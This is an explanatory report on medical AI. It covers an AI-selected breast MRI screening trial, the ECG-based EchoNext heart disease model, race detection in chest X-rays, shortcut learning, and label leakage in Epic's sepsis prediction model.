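| Component | What the researchers trained it to do | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer signs | Tell mammograms with a current cancer from normal ones | Confirmed diagnoses |
| Masking | Rank normal mammograms by how easily they could hide a cancer | Radiologists' opinions |
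| Risk | Pick out, among women with no current cancer, those who will have a diagnosis within five years | Later diagnoses |

The cancer signs component also uses a commercial detection program from the company Lunit. The software puts the three scores on a common scale and gives them equal weight. It then multiplies the result by (110 − age) ÷ 70, according to the trial's registration, Karolinska University Hospital's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The multiplier is 1 at age 40 and 0.51 at age 74, so the oldest women need nearly twice as high an unadjusted score as the youngest to qualify. This adjustment is meant to offer MRI to roughly similar proportions of younger and older women. It probably lowers the number of cancers found per scan, because breast cancer is more common in older women.

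Before reporting on the trial, Strand and colleagues tested the AISmartDensity score on stored mammograms that radiologists had read as normal. The 8% of examinations with the highest scores included 33% of the cancers diagnosed over the next three years. The best measure of breast density, the usual basis for offering extra scans, captured 13%. The AUC was 0.72 for AISmartDensity and 0.61 for density. The test used images from 258 women with cancer and 1,785 without, whom the researchers resampled to match the cancer rates in Swedish screening.

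The score picked out 39% of the low-grade cancers but only 16% of the aggressive, high-grade ones, about the same share as the best density measure. High-grade tumours tend to grow fast, so some of them may not have existed when the women had their mammograms.

AISmartDensity's advantage over the density measures also shrank when the researchers left out the 4% of examinations with the highest cancer signs scores, on the assumption that a clinic using AI to read mammograms would already have caught those cancers. It then picked out 21% of the remaining cancers, compared with 9% to 13% for the density measures. The radiologists in Stockholm read mammograms without AI, so AISmartDensity would probably find fewer extra cancers in a programme that had adopted MASAI's method.

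### What the extra scans found

Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, reported the first results. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to April 2023. The software scored 59,354 women, and 4,103 (6.9%) passed the cut-off. An error left 282 of these without an invitation. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The investigators randomly assigned 663 to a single MRI scan and 652 to no extra test. In the MRI group, 104 women never had the scan, mostly because they did not attend.

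MRI found 36 cancers in the other 559 women, or 64 per 1,000, more than ten times the usual rate for screening mammograms in Sweden. Radiologists recalled 95 women after the MRI and took biopsies from 71, so 35 women had a biopsy that found no cancer. The other 24 recalled women had findings that doctors could not locate for a biopsy, and most of them faced repeat scans for up to two years.

Few of the 36 cancers looked harmless. Three had reached the lymph nodes. Surgery showed that five were purely in situ and only three were of the lowest grade, whereas most of the extra invasive cancers in MASAI were of the lowest grade.

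For 16 of the 36 cancers, the masking or risk score was higher than the cancer signs score, so a detection program alone might have missed some of these women. Some of the other mammograms showed subtle signs of cancer in hindsight, and the investigators planned a study in which radiologists would re-read the mammograms. If a second reading reveals many of the cancers, clinics could start with that and avoid some of the MRI scans.

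### Early detection failure

The investigators published the trial's primary outcome, early detection failure, on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) defines this as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, within 27 months. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without, a difference of 21.3. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, so they account for most of the effect.

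These rates are based on very few failures. The control group's rate of 26.1 per 1,000 corresponds to 17 failures among 652 women, and the MRI group's rate of 4.8 per 1,000 corresponds to about three. Chance would produce such a gap well under 1% of the time, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is 8 to 35 per 1,000.

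The safest analysis compares all the women by assigned group, because those who skip a scan may differ from those who attend. Accounts of the trial differ on whether the published rates do this. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, applies the rates to women who were offered MRI, while Hall applies them to women who had it. No whole number of failures among either 663 or 559 women gives 4.8 per 1,000, so the figure may include a statistical adjustment or leave out some participants.

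The main finding holds even if the rate of 4.8 covers only women who had the scan. If the 104 women who missed it had failures at the control group's rate, the rate for the whole MRI group would be about 8 per 1,000, still less than a third of the rate without MRI.

Dividing 1,000 by 21.3 gives 47, so it takes about 47 scans to avert one failure if the rates describe women who had the scan. If they describe women who were offered a scan, it takes about 47 offers, which would lead to about 40 scans. Because the counts are small, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 120.

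The outcome also seems to favour MRI, because it appears to exclude cancers found on the extra scan, whatever their size, but to count large tumours found at a control woman's next mammogram. About a quarter of the tumours that the MRI scans found in 2024 measured 17 mm or more, and some had reached the lymph nodes. If these counted as failures, the rate in the MRI group would almost certainly be higher than 4.8 per 1,000. Excluding them is a reasonable way to measure delay, but the lower rate does not show that fewer women had large tumours. The fall in interval cancers does not have this problem.

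MRI found 36 cancers in this trial and averted about 12 to 14 failures, so more than half of those cancers would not have become failures within 27 months. As in MASAI, some may have been overdiagnosed.

Nobody yet knows whether the scans will prevent deaths, and Gudmundsson reports that the investigators want longer follow-up. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes another new study that gives some reason for caution, because MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers.

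### How much the AI contributed

All the women randomised in ScreenTrustMRI had a high AI score, and the trial randomly assigned them to MRI or no MRI. It is therefore good evidence that MRI leads to earlier diagnosis in women selected by AISmartDensity, but it cannot show that another selection method would have achieved less with the same number of scans. To test that, researchers would have to randomise women between selection by AI and selection by breast density.

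Other evidence suggests that the score does identify women at higher risk. Gudmundsson reports that just under 3 per 1,000 women whom the software classed as low-risk had an early detection failure, compared with 26 per 1,000 high-risk women without MRI. The high-risk women had volunteered for a trial, and some may have done so because they had reason to worry, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly ninefold difference.

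The investigators' claim that AI selection is nearly four times as efficient as selection by breast density depends on a comparison with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, against 64 in Stockholm. But the trials took place in different countries and recruited women differently, and DENSE's youngest participants were 50 instead of 40. The Dutch investigators randomised women first and then invited only the MRI group, and 59% accepted, according to DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers in Women* (2026). The Swedish investigators asked for consent before randomising, and 34% agreed.

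The earlier test on stored mammograms is a fairer comparison because it applied both methods to the same women. Of the women AISmartDensity selected, 2.9% had a cancer diagnosis within three years, compared with 1.1% of those selected by the best density measure. That ratio of 2.7 is still a large advantage.

The two methods also select largely different women. Of the 5,515 women in Stockholm with extremely dense breasts, the software selected only 682. A programme that switched from density to AI would stop offering MRI to most of these women, and Salim and colleagues accept that the switch might miss some cancers that selection by density would catch.

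Salim and colleagues estimate that if an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, AI selection would cost about as much per cancer found as ordinary screening. This does not show whether the benefit to patients is worth the money. AISmartDensity is still a research tool without regulatory approval, and its developers trained it only on images from one manufacturer's machines. Scanner time is another constraint, and a second Dutch trial, DENSE-2, is testing faster supplemental screening.

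### Pancreatic cancer on CT scans read as normal

Pancreatic cancer is harder to screen for because it is much rarer. Surgeons can seldom remove it once it causes symptoms, so early detection could matter a great deal. The Mayo Clinic's REDMOD found signs of it on CT scans more than a year before diagnosis, but only about 13 in 100,000 Americans develop the disease each year. If 100,000 people had a CT scan for some other reason and 50 of them had an unnoticed early pancreatic cancer, a model with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 38 of the 50 and nearly 10,000 healthy people. About one flag in 270 would be right. Even with 99% specificity, only about one in 28 would be. Doctors would then have to investigate the pancreas of each person flagged, often by passing an ultrasound probe into the stomach under sedation and sometimes by taking a sample with a needle. More of the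 flags would be right in groups at higher risk, such as people over 50 with newly diagnosed diabetes, of whom about 8 in 1,000 develop pancreatic cancer within three years. If the model with 90% specificity flagged 6 of those 8, it would also flag about 99 of the others, so about one flag in 18 would be right.

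## Structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram: EchoNext

Structural heart disease includes narrowed or leaking valves, weak or thickened heart muscle, and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It is far more common than pancreatic cancer and often goes unnoticed until it causes symptoms. The follow-up test is usually an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that is painless and uses no radiation, whereas following up a suspected pancreatic cancer can mean sedation and a needle. EchoNext, a model from Columbia University and the New York hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, uses electrocardiograms (ECGs) to find people who should have an echocardiogram. ECGs are cheaper and more common than echocardiograms.

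### What the two tests show

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. In an ECG, electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the changing voltage, and the standard 12-lead recording shows about ten seconds of it from twelve angles. Doctors mainly use it to find abnormal rhythms, blocked coronary arteries and past heart attacks. An echocardiogram shows the heart's walls and valves moving. It also lets a cardiologist measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction means the muscle is weak.

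A faulty valve is a mechanical problem, so it affects the ECG only indirectly. If the aortic valve narrows, for example, the left ventricle has to pump against higher pressure. As *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains, this can thicken the muscle and slow the electrical wave, and both changes may show on the tracing. But these signs are unreliable when doctors read the tracing by eye. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the work on EchoNext, recalls in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* that medical schools taught that an ECG cannot show structural heart disease. A cardiologist who suspects it orders an echocardiogram.

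### How the developers trained it

The developers paired each ECG with an echocardiogram that the same patient had within the following year. They took the label from the echocardiogram rather than from a cardiologist's reading of the ECG, so the model could learn signs that cardiologists do not know. In 2025, NewYork-Presbyterian reported a training set of more than 1.2 million pairs from 230,000 patients, but in its 2026 announcements it reported 700,000 pairs.

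*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* lists the echocardiogram findings, any one of which counted as structural heart disease: an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick, moderate or severe valve disease, moderate or severe weakness of the right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries, or a sizeable collection of fluid around the heart. All the patients had been sent for an echocardiogram, so the training data contain no labels for people whom no doctor suspected of having heart disease.

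EchoNext is a convolutional network. It slides small filters along the tracing, and each filter responds strongly where the voltage follows a particular short pattern. Later layers combine these responses to detect longer patterns. A smaller version that the developers released to other researchers takes 250 voltage measurements a second from each of the twelve leads, or 30,000 for a ten-second recording. The model also uses age, sex and five standard measurements, such as heart rate.

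### The comparison with cardiologists

The developers published their main study in *Nature* in July 2025. EchoNext's AUC was 0.85 on patients from their own hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 at outside hospitals, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. The developers also asked 13 cardiologists to judge from ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. The cardiologists were right 64% of the time on their own and 69% when they could see EchoNext's score, compared with 77% for EchoNext.

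Accounts differ on the size of this test. Columbia DBMI describes 3,200 ECGs, but NewYork-Presbyterian describes 3,200 reviews, half of them with EchoNext's help. If several cardiologists reviewed the same ECG, the test used fewer than 3,200 ECGs.

Cardiologists could fairly object that they never perform this task. In a clinic they would ask about breathlessness, listen for a murmur and order an echocardiogram if they were still in doubt. The 64% therefore does not measure how well they diagnose structural heart disease, but it does show that ECGs contain information about the disease that expert readers miss. This matters because doctors order ECGs for many other reasons, and most of these recordings never lead to an echocardiogram.

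The result for cardiologists who saw EchoNext's score is harder to dismiss. They would have done better by copying its answer every time. AJMC (2025) quotes the study as saying that this "warrants further exploration". One likely explanation is that cardiologists who doubt the score have little to check it against, because it relies on signs they don't know how to read. If so, they would overrule more right answers than wrong ones.

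### The silent run

A more useful comparison is with the way doctors now choose patients for echocardiograms. In 2023, the developers ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram. The patients' doctors did not know about it. EchoNext flagged 9% of the patients, more than 7,500 people. Over the next year, 55% of those flagged had an echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three-quarters of these scans found structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

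The doubling was found in patients whom EchoNext had flagged and a doctor had separately decided to scan. This shows that the score adds something to doctors' judgement, but the rate among flagged patients whom no doctor referred could be much lower. The developers estimate that scanning those patients too would have led to about 2,000 more diagnoses. That is fewer than the roughly 2,500 that a rate of three-quarters would imply, and it may still be too high if doctors had referred the sicker patients.

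The developers also ran a prospective study called DISCOVERY. Medical Dialogues reports that 73% of the high-risk participants had previously unrecognised structural heart disease. That is close to the rate in the silent run, but the margin of error is wide because the study was small.

### Clearance and an independent test

On 8 June, the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared Elias's company, Pathway Labs, to sell EchoNext for use in adults without pacemakers (FDA, 2026). Clearance means the regulator found EchoNext substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, in this case software that looks for a single heart muscle disease on ECGs. Many headlines called this an approval, which is a different and more demanding process.

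The company supported its application with data on 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. Each patient had an ECG and an echocardiogram no more than 30 days apart.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% |
| Weak left ventricle | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% |
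| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| High pressure in the lung arteries | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% |
| Severely thickened left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

More than a third of these patients had structural heart disease, which is why 61.6% of the flags were correct. If 50 in every 1,000 people having a routine ECG had it, EchoNext would flag 37 of those 50 and 236 of the other 950 at the same sensitivity and specificity, so about one flag in seven would be correct. That is 27% of everyone tested, three times the share flagged in the silent run. The silent run probably used a stricter threshold, so a hospital that buys the cleared version should not expect three-quarters of its flags to be correct.

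EchoNext also misses a lot of disease, including nearly half of the narrowed aortic valves. About 15% of the patients it did not flag had structural heart disease. The FDA therefore specifies that doctors should not use EchoNext to make or confirm a diagnosis, or to decide that a patient needs no follow-up.

Doctors can already use EchoNext for free through OpenEvidence, an online platform for clinicians with 650,000 American physicians among its users, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* (2026). The hospital group has invested in Pathway Labs, and Columbia has applied for a patent, so tests by outsiders are especially valuable.

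*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller released version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on the developers' own test data, a modest drop for a new hospital. But the model's probabilities for individual conditions were far too high. The average predicted chance of a narrowed aortic valve was 40%, when only 5% of the patients had one.

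The same thing happened on the developers' own data, so the fault lay in the model and not in the new hospital. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected it with a formula that needs no local data. The log-odds of a probability q is ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), and if p is the share of training patients who had the condition, then:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If p is 5%, a model probability of 50% becomes 5%, and 90% becomes 32%. The correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. The cleared product avoids this problem because it gives only yes-or-no flags, but anyone who took the released model's percentages at face value would greatly overestimate the risk.

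### Randomised trials of ECG alerts

EchoNext's developers have not yet published a randomised trial of it, but other researchers have tested similar models. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the first large trial, EAGLE, in which investigators randomised 120 primary care teams treating 22,641 adults to receive a model's results or to work as usual. When the model flagged a patient, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got reminders.

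Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the alerts and 1.6% without, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Overall use of echocardiograms hardly changed (19.2% with the alerts and 18.2% without), because the alerts mainly affected the 6% of patients whom the model had flagged. Even with the emails, only half of those patients had the scan.

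Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found much the same among 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, with no increase in echocardiograms. Among flagged patients who had a scan, 34% had a low ejection fraction when doctors received alerts, compared with 20% when they did not. Doctors who received alerts also consulted cardiologists more often about these patients, which may have helped them choose whom to scan. Deaths within 30 days did not differ. As *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out, neither trial was designed to show that patients benefited, and treatment for a weak heart takes longer than a month to save many lives.

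One trial did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) compared hospital patients whose doctors received warnings from an ECG model with patients whose doctors did not, 15,965 in all. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. The model predicted the risk of death, not structural disease. Flagged patients received more intensive care when their doctors got the warning, but the investigators could not fully explain how the warnings reduced deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, identified no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main result. A second trial would be needed before relying on this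 finding.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which ECG alerts for one type of heart attack cut the median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes.

Two trials of EchoNext itself are under way. SAGE is testing it in emergency departments in New York. HEART-AI, at the Montreal Heart Institute, will show doctors EchoNext's scores for randomly selected patients, according to Tundra Space's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*.

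### Acting on a flag that nobody can check

EchoNext can indicate which type of heart disease may be present, but a cardiologist usually cannot tell from the tracing whether it is right. The prediction may be based on a real effect of the disease or on a feature that merely correlated with it in the training data. By contrast, when software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at it and disagree.

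Peck, Tabuena and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of a Deep Learning Model for Automated Screening*, surveyed 102 emergency department patients about EchoNext. Of these patients, 72% were comfortable with AI identifying possible heart disease, and 94% were comfortable if a physician also reviewed its recommendation. But a physician who reviews only the tracing offers little protection, since cardiologists in the *Nature* study did worse with EchoNext's score than EchoNext did alone.

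The echocardiogram is a much better check. It shows the valves and muscle directly, and the cardiologist reading it does not need to know why EchoNext flagged the patient. If the flag came from a shortcut, the scan will usually be normal, and the patient will have lost some time and perhaps been worried. Nobody has to start treatment based on the flag alone. The scans also let a hospital track the share of flags that are correct and notice if it falls, for instance after the hospital buys new ECG machines.

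This works only for the patients EchoNext flags. If it misses disease in some group of people, no scan follows and nobody learns of the mistake. To measure how often that happens, a hospital would also have to scan a random sample of unflagged patients. Doctors may also take the absence of a flag as reassurance, despite the FDA's conditions.

Clinics also need enough staff to scan the patients a model flags. *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026) reports that more than 40% of first outpatient heart scans already find nothing significant, which strains cardiology clinics' capacity. The earlier trials avoided adding to this load, but their models flagged fewer than one patient in ten. Peck and colleagues surveyed 52 emergency clinicians and found that 95% were concerned about whether patients would get follow-up, and 86% about legal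 liability.

EchoNext's flag would not have helped one 45-year-old man if the SAGE trial had not arranged a follow-up echocardiogram. He came to a New York emergency department in February 2025, short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and the doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext flagged his ECG as part of the trial, and the echocardiogram revealed advanced disease of the heart muscle. He had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* mentions two other patients who had valve operations after a flag. These cases cannot show how often EchoNext helps.

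Some models make predictions that no second test can check. No scan can confirm that a patient is likely to die within 90 days, for example, so the doctors who received mortality warnings could only examine the patient again and decide whether to step up care.

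## Unintended information in medical data: race in chest X-rays and the Epic sepsis model

EchoNext finds heart disease from signs in an ECG that cardiologists cannot read. A model with this ability can also pick up information its developers never meant it to use, such as a patient's race or the hospital that took an X-ray. If it uses hospital records, it can detect that a doctor already suspects a disease and then predict that disease. A model that relies on such information may score well in tests but fail in a clinic.

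### Race in X-rays

Most radiologists believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do it, with patients' self-reported race as the label. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections, in Boston, at Stanford and at Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on patients held out from training, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each model on the other two collections. Models trained on other kinds of image had AUCs of 0.81 for mammograms, 0.91 for hand X-rays and up to 0.96 for chest CT.

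The researchers then tested whether the models were recognising something other than race, such as weight or disease, which could happen if Black patients at these hospitals were heavier on average or had different diseases. They measured how well such facts predicted race without an image, and how well the models predicted race from images that lacked a suspected clue.

| What the model had to go on | AUC for identifying Black patients |
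|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these facts comes close to explaining the models' accuracy. Differences in equipment do not seem to explain it either, because models trained on images from one type of machine or one hospital also did well. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, a drop the researchers do not discuss. Disease may therefore contribute more to the accuracy than their other tests suggest.

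Degrading the images weakened the signal but did not remove it. The models still performed well when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. The models still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they usually did as well with one ninth of a full-size image as with the whole.

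It would therefore be hard to edit images so that a model could not detect race. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, and did not test whether models trained to diagnose disease use race. They go beyond their evidence when they conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups.

### How a shortcut works

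Suppose developers train a pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats very sick patients, and 300 of its X-rays come from people with pneumonia, compared with only 20 at hospital B. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave recognisable traces in the images.

A model that had learned nothing about lungs could use these traces as a shortcut, giving every image from hospital A a score of 0.30 and every image from hospital B a score of 0.02. If we randomly paired patients with pneumonia and patients without it, the model would rank about 55% of pairs correctly, because the ill patient came from A and the healthy one from B. It would rank about 3% the wrong way round and give both patients the same score in the rest, which count as half right. The AUC is therefore 0.76, although within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than guessing. Testing on held-out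 patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works for them too.

In practice, a model is more likely to combine the shortcut with real signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. Suppose a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. At hospital A, the shadow raises a patient's probability of pneumonia from 30% to 68%. At hospital B, it raises the probability from 2% to 9%. Both figures are correct, so using the scanner traces makes the model more accurate at these two hospitals. A third hospital then buys the model. This hospital has the same scanners as B, but 30% of its patients have pneumonia, as at A. The model gives a patient with the shadow a 9% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is 68%, and the patient may go home untreated.

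Researchers have found such shortcuts in real models. *Drop the shortcuts* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that detected COVID-19 partly from marks on the X-rays.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to recognise normal images and three abnormal findings. To measure how much each model had learned about race, they froze the part that analyses the image and trained a new final layer to predict race from its output. They did the same for age and sex. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how much a model encoded race and the gap between racial groups was 0.71.

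A correlation like this does not prove that the models used race, and later evidence is mixed. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings that models trained for a single diagnosis encode race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose seems to have added little. It also notes that earlier findings of models missing more disease in Black patients tend to weaken after researchers account for age, sex and which diseases the patients had. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026) found that the early layers of one X-ray model encoded race most weakly but led to the largest gaps between groups.

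Part of the disagreement may come from treating two problems as one. A model may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in one group, which lowers the AUC for that group. Or it may give everyone in one group slightly higher scores. The two groups' AUCs can then be equal, but with a shared threshold, the higher-scoring group gets more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared these problems in 117 chest X-ray models. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups within the Boston hospital or within Stanford, but false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the typical Boston model, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest. The groups with the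 lowest false alarm rates also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, which is the pattern a shared threshold would produce.

The pattern persisted when the researchers trained the image-analysing part of the model on racially balanced data, and even when they gave it random weights. Better-balanced data is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. A hospital could instead examine the threshold for each group, although setting different thresholds would mean openly using patients' recorded race. The AUC result is less certain than the false-alarm result, because an AUC gap in Boston typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

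Developers can also try to remove demographic shortcuts during training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, several methods nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC, but this did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and demographic group they tested, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

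Models that encoded the least demographic information held up best on average, which is some reason to prefer them. But Gupta and colleagues' results show that encoding less of it is no guarantee, so a hospital would still have to measure error rates on its own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis before it develops, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version computed a weighted sum of items in a patient's record, converted it to a score from 0 to 100, and updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

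Some of those items record what clinicians do. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (which rises when organs lack oxygen) and often antibiotics. In old records, these orders regularly come before a diagnosis of sepsis, so a model trained on those records learns to use the orders to predict sepsis. On the ward, the order raises the patient's score, and the alert then warns the doctor about sepsis they already suspect. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

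Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study by Michigan researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One reason for the gap was that Epic had labeled sepsis cases using billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

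Results elsewhere varied widely. In a nine-hospital study described in Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A meta-analysis covered by TechTarget found an average AUC of 0.65.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for leakage. It analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and changed only which of the model's scores it counted.

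| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of alerts were correct, the same rate as alerting on patients at random. The distinction between the last two rows matters because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the formal criteria.

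Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model, and the records contained less information at that stage, with a median of 22 orders compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that excluded clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's fall could therefore be due to the harder task, with leakage a likely cause of the rest, but in either case the model did not find patients before their doctors did.

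Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still help, for example by prompting a busy team to act sooner, but it would then be a reminder rather than an early warning.

### The revised version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians acted. The old version, running in the background on the same patients,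 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement suggests that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicion.

The test still could not fully separate the model's performance from clinicians' decisions. The researchers counted an infection only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis counted as not having it. Staff also saw the new version's alerts, which could have prompted some of those cultures and antibiotics, making the alerts look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced the model, which is reassuring. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's inputs still include procedures and the medicines patients were given.

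Good care can also begin before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians surveyed about real cases would have started antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met the definition. An alert can therefore come several hours before the definition is met and still be late. Wong and colleagues also compared the alerts with clinicians' first orders. Among the cases the model detected, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

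False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The test excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the developer advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

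### Tests that expose these failures

Testing a model at other hospitals is the most direct way to find a shortcut that depends on local scanners or habits, but it is less useful for finding one that exists everywhere. Gichoya and colleagues' models recognised race almost as well at new hospitals as at their own, so a diagnostic model that relied on race might pass this test and still treat groups differently.

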